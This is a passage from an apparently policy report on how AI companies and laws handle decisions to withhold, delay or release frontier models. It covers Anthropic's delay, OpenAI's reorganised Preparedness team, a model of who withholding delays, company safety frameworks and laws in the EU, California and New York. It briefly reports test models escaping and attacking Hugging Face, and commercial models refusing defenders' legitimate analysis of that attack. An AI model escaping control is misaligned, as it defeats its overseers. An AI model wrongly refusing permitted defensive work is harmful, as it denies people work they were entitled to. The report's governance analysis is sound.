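Amodei still called a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", but he also wrote that six weeks was a very substantial delay when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had chosen to slow down alone, nine months after dropping its promise to do so. This doesn't refute the company's argument, which concerns longer pauses, but it shows that Anthropic thought it could accept a delay of several weeks.

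*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, and that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors had also heard rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. On 2 December, the July version of the policy was still current (Anthropic, 2026), so the company had announced the delay and the 14-day wait without writing either into its policy. It can therefore end both without amending the policy.

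### Loss of memory

A decision not to release is also easier to reverse after the people who made it have left. Their successors hear from sales staff and product teams what the company is giving up, but may never hear why it accepted that loss.

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), this happened at the end of July, and senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for biological risk, hacking and other subjects. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that the decision came days after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

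OpenAI denied the *Financial Times* report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the leaders for each subject all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its story. Both agreed that OpenAI had divided the work by subject, and they disagreed mostly about whether what remained was still a team.

The people had also changed. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, moved to work on self-improving AI. OpenAI had long before moved the team's founder, Aleksander Mądry, from that job to another research role, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, among those who had left the company.

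There is a good case for spreading the work out, because a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with the engineers can change what the engineers build. OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August, after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold, so the reorganisation did not stop it from holding back. Nobody has shown that the reorganisation led to the reversal of any refusal. But it does make the company more likely to forget the reasons for its decisions. A biology specialist may remember exactly why the company withheld a biological tool, but fewer people will remember how it weighed one kind of risk against another, and a later executive may not know whom to ask.

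### A test for reversals

Pressure often prompts a review, and there is nothing wrong with that. What matters is whether the review finds something that answers the original reason for saying no. Four questions help to tell:

1. Has the evidence about the danger changed?
2. Have safeguards improved enough to deal with the original concern?
3. Have rivals already made the same ability available to the people from whom the company was withholding it?
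4. Has only the pressure changed, for instance because of lost revenue, a rival's publicity or a friendlier political mood?

New evidence, better safeguards or a rival's release can justify a reversal if the change is large enough and relates to the original reason, but a change in pressure alone can't. A company may also discover that its first judgement was wrong when it was made, in which case it should say what the mistake was. Reviewers can't assess any of this unless they know the original reason.

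The question about rivals is the easiest to answer too generously, because some rival has nearly always released something similar.

### A model of who withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats this question mathematically. It considers a developer whose model is useful for both attack and defence, and compares four policies by their effect on society as a whole: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by publication of the weights, immediate open weights with default safeguards, and immediate open weights with minimal restrictions.

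Withholding a model affects three groups differently. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Many defenders have little money and can't get access in those ways. Opportunistic attackers cause harm mainly when a tool is easy to get.

In the model, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ_S and defenders at a constant rate λ_D, so the average wait is 1/λ. The baseline rates, which are illustrative rather than measured, are 0.95 and 0.70 a year, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. Commey also assumes that the two groups' waits are independent, that a substitute is either good enough or useless, and that the developer sticks to its policy.

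If the developer withholds the model, the chance that a group has found a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λt). Immediate release raises the group's chance of having access to 1, an increase of e^(−λt). At the baseline rates, the increase after one year is 0.39 for sophisticated attackers and 0.50 for defenders, so if the model is equally useful to both, defenders lose more from withholding. Commey's main result is that, in general, withholding gives sophisticated attackers more access over time than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster (λ_S > λ_D), even if later access is discounted.

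This does not mean the developer should release the model. Opportunistic attackers have few substitutes, so they gain almost the full benefit of release. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps attackers slightly more (0.68 against 0.61) because the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders. Nobody can recall the weights if the release turns out badly.

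Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages aren't the odds that each policy is right, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The share for controlled access fell to 7.7% when Commey narrowed the ranges and rose to 32.3% when Commey widened them. A reviewer couldn't settle an actual case with the model but could use it to see what they need to find out. Commey lists six of the necessary quantities that remain unmeasured.

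It also gives a way to judge a head start like Project Glasswing. A head start works only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

With the baseline figures, in which defenders need about five months on average, a nine-week head start gives a chance of about 33%, and a one-year head start about 70%. If defenders are slow and attackers fast (μ = 0.5 and λ_S = 4), a year gives only 11%. Anthropic's position was easier than the formula implies, because after the head start it hosted the model with safeguards and kept the weights private.

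### When a rival's release makes withholding pointless

If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model does not limit that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey shows that withholding is then worthwhile only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or lasting harm to outweigh what defenders and other users lose.

A rival's launch can justify a reversal only if the rival's system has the particular ability that caused the concern. A model that finds software flaws is not a substitute for one that breaks into networks by itself. People must also be able to use the system. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, which rules out most amateurs. If the rival offers only hosted access with good safeguards, opportunistic attackers may be no better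 off than before.

In the model, a company that releases because rivals will soon catch up still speeds attackers up, since the rates at which attackers obtain a substitute through separate routes add together. If attackers start with a rate of 0.95 a year and a new release adds 0.5, their average wait falls from about thirteen months to about eight.

Releasing a withheld model may not speed attackers up by much. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in tests during 2025. This suggests that withholding such an ability delays attackers by months rather than years, although the gap between release dates does not measure how long a real attacker needs to obtain and use a model.

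A rival's release is irrelevant to some decisions not to release. A chatbot that flatters vulnerable users harms them whether or not another company's chatbot does the same.

### The test applied to earlier cases

| Decision | What had changed | Was it justified? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases the full GPT-2, 2019 | No strong evidence of misuse; others had released larger models | Mostly, though detection was still weak |
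| Google launches Bard, 2023 | ChatGPT was available; Google reported better safety scores but also accepted more risk | Only partly |
| Anthropic releases Claude, 2023 | A rival had started the race | Yes if the worry was a race; not shown if it was misuse |
| Google restores pictures of people in Gemini, 2024 | A new model and better tests | Probably, though Google published no results |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, 2026 | The danger was greater, but safeguards were much stronger | Arguable, because outside testers were still making progress against them |
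| Meta considers face recognition for glasses, 2026 | Templates would stay on the phone; staff also liked the political timing | Not on the reasons given so far |

Bard is the clearest example of a developer giving a rival's launch too much weight when reversing a decision not to release. ChatGPT made chatbots widely available, so Google could no longer prevent their misuse by withholding its own. But Google had refused to release Meena because it failed standards of safety and fairness, and a competitor's launch could not make Google's answers fairer.

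Anthropic's rewrite of its policy does poorly on the same test. Anthropic acted on a forecast, since by its own account the situation with rivals that worried it had not arisen. It also did not argue in the policy that the danger had fallen. In its defence, a company can probably think more clearly about such a rule before a crisis than during one. But Anthropic could have kept the rule and stated what evidence about rivals would suspend it, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

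### The harm done by a mistaken refusal

A test for reversals should not make all of them difficult, because some refusals are wrong. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused, apparently because their safeguards treated the attack code as a sign of bad intentions. Commey recounts that the staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on their own machines. The safeguards blocked individual requests rather than the release of a model, but withholding a model can hinder defenders in the same way.

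The harm from withholding a model is easy to miss. If a released model helps a criminal, there may be a victim and a news story, but few people hear about a flaw that a defender without the model didn't find in time. Developers can also profit from a mistaken refusal. Commey points out that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue and its hold over customers, even if it does nothing for security. Such a company may present its decision as caution while keeping a model closed for longer than is good for society.

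Reviewers should therefore look for evidence against the refusal as seriously as they look for evidence of danger. They also have options between upholding it and dropping it. Hugging Face recommended that the commercial developers keep their safeguards and that defenders prepare a vetted model of their own for emergencies. Commey suggests that the developer could give identified emergency responders access to the blocked abilities for a particular case, log what they do and review it afterwards.

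## What do the companies' own rules require to be written down?

Reviewers can compare the reversal of a decision not to release with the original reason only if someone wrote that reason down. The leading developers have published rules on what their staff must document, mostly in their frontier safety policies. Most of the required documents exist to justify going ahead, and the rules are much less detailed when a company decides not to.

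### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has the most detailed rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has the Risk Report as its main document and requires the company to publish one every three to six months. Each report covers the risks from Anthropic's models as of a stated date, no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic publishes a system card when it launches a model, but it publishes Risk Reports whether or not it has launched one.

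In each report, Anthropic must describe the kinds of catastrophe it considered, the test results and other evidence, and how well its safeguards work. It must also assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic argues for continuing partly because rivals' models pose much the same danger, and it judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must also set out what it knows about those rivals, how the comparison affected its judgement, and what it did to warn the public.

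Specialists draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide on any development or deployment plans that follow. They must promptly send their decisions, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. These documents are the closest thing to a decision record in Anthropic's rules, because they contain the decision, its evidence and the objections, and the two decision-makers are identifiable. But the executives do not have to state what would make them reconsider.

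If Anthropic began using a risky model internally between reports, it must also publicly discuss in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still appears reasonable given what it has since learned. This is an unusually good rule, but it applies only to decisions to go ahead. If Anthropic decides not to use a model, nobody has to re-examine that decision until someone wants to overturn it. The difference is understandable, because using a model by mistake could be catastrophic, while holding one back by mistake is usually just expensive.

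Anthropic could still record a refusal to release as a safeguard, though its policy doesn't require this. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep the safeguard as described or track and report noteworthy changes. So if it had written that restricted access was keeping a risk low, it would have to report lifting the restriction.

### When an unreleased model must appear in public

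Some of Anthropic's duties to publish apply to internal deployment as well as release, but only for two kinds of risk. These are misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the automation of AI research.

| What Anthropic does with the model | What it must publish under version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Deploys it publicly, when it is significantly more capable than any model whose risks the company has publicly analysed | An analysis of the model's risks |
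| Uses it internally, when its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already analysed | An analysis within 30 days of determining this |
| Uses it internally, when the only worry is that it could help hackers or people making weapons | Nothing |
| Trains it and never uses it | Nothing |

A model in either of the top two rows will normally also appear in the next Risk Report. Anthropic must at least include any internal model it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

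The third row matters because hacking was the reason Anthropic gave for withholding Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had kept the model entirely to itself, and the model had raised no new concern about misalignment or automated research, the policy would not have required the company to publish anything.

Still, the rules for internal models have some effect. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, which it called Model 1 and Model 2. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Model 2 was the more capable and that staff were using it heavily to write software and automate engineering work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on how it covers unreleased models and on the company's review before internal deployment. Outsiders rarely learn this much about a model they can't use.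 But the policy only required Anthropic to assess the risks of such a model, and did not require it to explain why customers could not have it. Code names are also hard to trace, so a later reader will need another document to find out whether Model 2 became a product.

### The dispute over the Mythos risk discussion

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), an earlier version of these rules, led to an argument about whether the company had published its analysis of Mythos Preview too late. The policy took effect on 24 February, the same day employees began using the model. Anthropic published its discussion of the model's risks on 7 April, when it announced Project Glasswing. Some of the launch partners had been using the model for weeks by then.

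Critics argued that giving the model to those partners was already a public deployment, which would have required Anthropic to publish at once. They pointed to the system card, where Anthropic seemed to treat the restricted April release as triggering that requirement. They saw no principled reason to count access for 40 additional organisations as public but not earlier access for some of the world's largest software companies.

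Defenders, who were not speaking for Anthropic, replied that a deployment is public when a member of the public can use the model, and nobody could simply sign up for this one. They suggested that the passage in the system card might have dated from when Anthropic still planned a general release. The critics answered that, on this reading, the policy had rules for models used internally and models on general sale, but none for models with limited access.

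Another complaint concerned internal use. Version 3.0 gave Anthropic 30 days to publish after determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published 42 days after internal use began, which was late only if it had made that determination before 8 March. The policy set no deadline for making the determination, and it was unclear whether the model qualified, since Anthropic had described one of the relevant risks as very low but higher than for previous models. The critic who raised the complaint thought it could be argued either way.

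Anthropic probably kept its rule about deployment, if "public" has its ordinary meaning. The rule itself is more open to criticism, because developers now handle their most worrying models by limiting access to them. In this case, limited access let outside companies run a model for weeks before the public could read about its risks.

Anthropic came closest to an official reply on 26 May, when it issued a revision that it described as refining its approach to updates about individual models. Its note on the change did not mention the dispute. Version 3.4 still does not define "publicly deploy" or set a deadline for the determination about internal models.

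### Who reads the full report

Anthropic shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July, Anthropic promised in its policy to give all of those staff the complete text. It said it made the change because some of the material is sensitive and the company had grown.

The public version has more redactions. Anthropic may remove material to comply with the law, to protect trade secrets or people's privacy, or to avoid helping someone cause harm. Since July it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason.

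Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the redactions stop a public reader from meaningfully judging the conclusions. A reviewer then receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment publicly on its reasoning, conclusions and redactions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve their selection. Since April the Trust has also been able to request a review of any report.

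METR's work on the August report shows that redaction can hide how close a figure is to a threshold. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared what Anthropic and METR had published. Anthropic wrote in the public version that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration in AI progress of less than a factor of 2, the threshold. METR had seen the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than 2" was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate at 1.2, and anyone reconsidering the judgement later would want to know the actual figure.

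In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

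### After Anthropic met its research threshold

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold after all. Under the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If models normally become 9 times more capable a year, by some measure of effective scale, a doubled pace would make them 81 times more capable in a year (9 × 9), not 18 times.

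Anthropic had revised this definition in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress level. Later readers need the July text to know what Anthropic meant when it wrote that it had met the threshold.

The determination appeared in an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale. Anthropic based it on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner pointed out that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of research. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom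 or on its policy page.

In February, by contrast, Anthropic had used the policy page to announce that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold. A company about to sell shares has strong legal reasons to tell investors about something like this. But employees or researchers who want the history of a safety threshold will look on the policy page, and few will think to read successive drafts of a prospectus.

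It is also unclear which duties the November determination triggered. Compulsory outside review depends on a report covering a highly capable *model*. Most of Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on this too, and also on its competitors. Anthropic announced that it met the threshold but did not identify a model that crossed it. In the same amendment, it deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The deletion may or may not be significant. If the determination concerned a model already in internal use, Anthropic would have to publish an analysis within 30 days, by 10 December at the latest. The company wrote that it was still evaluating the implications and that further reports would follow.

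Anthropic's next big decision came on 30 November, when it announced the delay to its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start on following the law he was proposing, and hoped to "formalize" them over time. Nolan reported that Amodei suggested the law require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one, compared with Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

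Anthropic has not written the delay into its policy, so one of the most important recent decisions to hold back is publicly recorded mainly in an essay. The delay to training and the pause in general release are two decisions that could end at different times and for different reasons, and a formal record would list them separately.

### How Anthropic keeps its old rules

Anthropic preserves its rules much better than its decisions. Its policy page has every version since September 2023, with dated notes on the changes. Many versions also have a redline, a copy that marks each deletion and insertion. The company must log every change, and the board must approve each one after consulting the Trust. As of May 2026, version 3.0, which changed the most, had no redline, though a redline of a complete rewrite might have been hard to read. Anthropic explained that rewrite in a separate post.

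Some of the notes are unflattering. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some of the tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It concluded that it needed a better process for tracking whether it was following its policy.

Anthropic also archives the safety goals that it has met or significantly changed. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes, for example, a goal set in February 2026 to match the combined ability of all its bug bounty participants to find jailbreaks, at least for the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The entry gives the original wording, the target date of 1 January 2027, how confident Anthropic was at the time, and the date in October when it judged the goal complete. Readers can therefore quickly compare the goal with the result. Anthropic could record decisions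 not to release in the same format with very little extra work.

The archive also preserves Anthropic's old promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the promise, which applied if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A rule like that partly documents any decision not to release, because a later reader knows what was missing and can check whether Anthropic has since built it. Under the current policy, most decisions not to release would be a matter of judgement, and a later reader could check them only if someone had written that judgement down.

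The policy sets no minimum period for keeping the unredacted reports, the internal criticism or the executives' decisions. The public documents may therefore outlast the private ones, which would best explain a decision not to release.

### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 comes closer to requiring a record of a decision not to release a model. Staff first compile a Capabilities Report with the evidence on whether a model has reached the High or Critical threshold. If it has, they also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur, which protections exist, how well they work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports before making its recommendation.

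The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can accept or reject that recommendation, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI has promised to document the group's decision and reasoning, so a recommendation against release should leave a written record, whatever happens afterwards. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. If leadership rejects the group's advice, the framework does not separately require leadership to write down why, although a later reviewer would need that explanation most.

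The framework also covers some systems that OpenAI never sells. Staff must evaluate agents used only inside the company if these substantially advance the frontier of ability. They must also reassess an existing model when a major change in how people can use it, such as publishing its weights, makes the earlier reports out of date. Because someone has to read a report to decide whether it is out of date, this provision comes closest of those discussed here to making staff consult an earlier judgement before they widen access.

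OpenAI does not have to publish any of this unless it goes ahead with a major deployment. It added a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, and in November it told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. If they do, OpenAI will have more delays and refusals to record, and more of its decisions will fall outside a publication requirement that begins at launch.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

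Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptably low. When a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds, a governance body within the company must find the safety case adequate before the model is made generally available. For models that could speed up AI research, this review also comes before large-scale internal use. A rejected safety case would be a valuable record, especially with the reviewers' objections attached, but Google DeepMind does not commit to publishing one. It does aim to inform governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public.

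Microsoft's 2025 framework likewise calls for a document in favour of release. Staff send the responsible executives the test results and a recommendation, in which they argue that they have reduced the risk enough, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. Microsoft also promises to pause if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, but the framework describes the paperwork for approval in much more detail than that for a pause.

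Meta's framework of the same year explicitly ruled out releasing a model that reached the "high" risk level. Development had to stop at "critical", the next level up. At either level, Meta would restrict access to a small group. A later reader who knows which level Meta assigned can therefore tell why it withheld a model, but Meta did not commit to publishing the level for models it did not release.

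xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, set some numerical limits in August 2025, including a target that its model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. A number like this could also serve as a test for reopening a refusal, since anyone can see what result would satisfy it. xAI also wrote that it intended to designate "risk owners" responsible for particular risks. That might one day help a successor find the right person to ask, though it does not amount to a duty to record what that person decided.

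### How far the duties depend on release

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of how much AI developers disclose, found that seven developers disclose their release stages, the steps a model goes through on its way to customers. This helps outsiders understand how a launch works, but it doesn't show which models stopped partway or whether the company ever decided not to release one.

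Release is the main trigger for public reporting. Anthropic must sometimes report on internal models, and OpenAI must sometimes evaluate them but does not have to publish the results. At any of the six companies, a finished model could be shelved with no public record if nobody used it, or if it worried staff for a reason outside the policy's list of severe risks.

That list also leaves out most of the features discussed earlier. Sycophancy, erotica and face recognition in glasses are not catastrophic risks as these policies use the term, so a company can fully comply with its frontier safety policy without recording why it withheld any of them.

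The table below compares the main duties. For Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, it refers to their 2025 frameworks.

| Company | Main document | Who decides | Must staff record the reasons for a refusal? | Must the company report publicly on a model it never releases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No specific duty, though decisions made with a Risk Report go to the board and the Trust | Only if staff use it and it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research |
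| OpenAI | Capabilities Report and, above a threshold, Safeguards Report | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Yes for the advisory group, but no separate duty for leadership | No |
| Google DeepMind | Safety case, once a model reaches a threshold | A governance body within the company | No specific duty | No, though it aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
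| Microsoft | Test results and a recommendation to deploy | Executive officers or their delegates | No specific duty | No |
| Meta | Risk assessment | A leadership team | No specific duty | No |
| xAI | Test results against set limits | Not specified, though it intends to name risk owners | No specific duty | No |

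## What does the law require developers to record, keep and disclose?

The biggest gap in AI companies' own rules is that staff rarely have to record why they decided against a release. Legislators could close this gap, but so far they mostly haven't. A company couldn't repeal a legal requirement the way it can change its own safety policy, as Anthropic did several times in 2026. Current law requires developers to give the fullest account when they launch a model, and much less when they keep one to themselves.

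### The EU's Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have extra duties to assess and reduce severe risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice or by other means. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the Code's part on severe risks, which is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

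Before a signatory places a model on the EU market, it must write a Safety and Security Model Report. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must normally have access by launch day, with no redactions except those required by national security law. The developer must give its reasons for proceeding, including:

- a detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable, with its safety margins
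- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how it made the decision, including whether outsiders' advice influenced it

This is most of what a good decision record needs. The list of conditions also works like a reopening condition for a decision to release, because if one of them is met, the developer must update its report and log what changed, why and when.

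The Code has no matching list for a decision not to release. A signatory that finds the risks unacceptable must keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary, then add safeguards and assess the risks again before going ahead. But a developer writes a Model Report only once it intends to launch, and the report must explain why it is proceeding but need not explain why it had earlier refused.

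The provision closest to covering decisions not to release is in a section on additional documentation. It requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions that form part of their systemic risk assessment and mitigation" and show them to the AI Office on request. A decision to withhold a dangerous model surely qualifies. However, the developer doesn't have to keep this information in one place and may compile it when the office asks. A file that staff assemble two years later has the same weakness as the interviews about the first Claude, because the staff already know how things turned out.

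The Code also sets different retention periods for different material:

| Material | How long a signatory must keep it |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the model, its test results and its safeguards | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| Information about serious incidents | At least 5 years from the document or the incident, whichever is later |
| Key decisions about risk | No period stated |

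If the model never goes on the market, the ten-year period never starts.

The Commission may still know that such a model exists, because the Act requires developers to notify it within two weeks of a model reaching the training threshold, or of learning that it will. This can happen long before a launch. Signatories must also run lighter tests throughout development. It is less clear how many of the other duties apply to a model that only staff use. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, exempts models used for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

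The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a withheld model, the power to request information matters most. The public would probably learn nothing from such a request, because the Commission has to protect confidential information that developers give it.

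### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. AGORA's online archive of AI laws includes the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most duties relevant here apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

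A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. This duty does not apply to a model that the developer decides not to deploy.

California's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so limited access can count. This is clearer than "publicly deploy" in Anthropic's policy, which caused the argument about Mythos Preview. Under California's definition, whether early access counted would depend on whether partners were mainly evaluating the model or mainly using it to find flaws in their own software. Partners in a programme like Project Glasswing probably do both.

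A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only people in the office with a specific need may read them. A state official may therefore know about a dangerous unreleased model that journalists and researchers cannot learn about through a public records request.

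The summaries may also omit the reason a company withheld a model. They cover the risk from the company's own use of the model, whereas a company usually withholds a model because of what outsiders might do with it. The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow, requiring a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a criminal directs step by step seems to fall outside the definition, however much the model helps. Anthropic's main worry about Mythos Preview was that attackers would use it, so the law's relevance to Anthropic's decision would depend on how much of the work the attackers left to the model.

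These provisions set a retention period only for redacted material. A developer that redacts a document it has to publish must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It has no general duty to keep internal memos, test records or minutes. If a developer decides against a release and publishes nothing as a result, it makes no redactions, so these provisions don't require it to keep any record of the decision.

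SB 53 limits what a company can say when it announces that it won't release a model. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. As worded, this applies to exaggerating a danger as well as hiding one. A company that called a model too dangerous to release, when its own tests showed otherwise, could be breaking the law. Its test results would be important evidence, though it might not have had to keep them.

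Large developers must also publish and comply with a safety framework that covers how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. This makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but the developer chooses which promises to include. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with the laws in California and the EU. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, calls this document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. If that is right, California may be unable to enforce OpenAI's promise to document its advisory group's reasoning.

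### New York's RAISE Act

New York came close to adopting much stronger rules on records. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025. In its original form, the act required large developers to keep documentation about their safety protocols for five years and show state officials unredacted versions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also required them to commission a yearly independent audit and keep the summary for the life of the model plus five years. The bill the legislature passed also required them to keep test results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests.

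These rules were still tied to deployment, but a later reviewer could have used the test records to check whether a danger had shrunk. Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text, so summaries written before then describe duties that are no longer in the law.

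The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is now nearly a copy of SB 53. It requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but no longer includes the wider duties to keep protocols and test records. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The remaining differences mostly make New York's law a little stricter. Large developers will send their summaries of risk from internal use to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any schedule other than every three months. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also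 file a statement naming their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A large developer that never releases a model therefore still has to file, but it doesn't have to list the models it is holding back.

The new office can also write rules, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps require developers to report important decisions not to release, without another bill. This seems the easiest route to such a rule in the United States, although developers would probably dispute whether the office's powers extend that far.

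### The White House Accord

These state laws have no federal counterpart. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. "Morally binding" means that nobody can take a signatory to court for breaking the Accord itself.

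The Accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed to the dates reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
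| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
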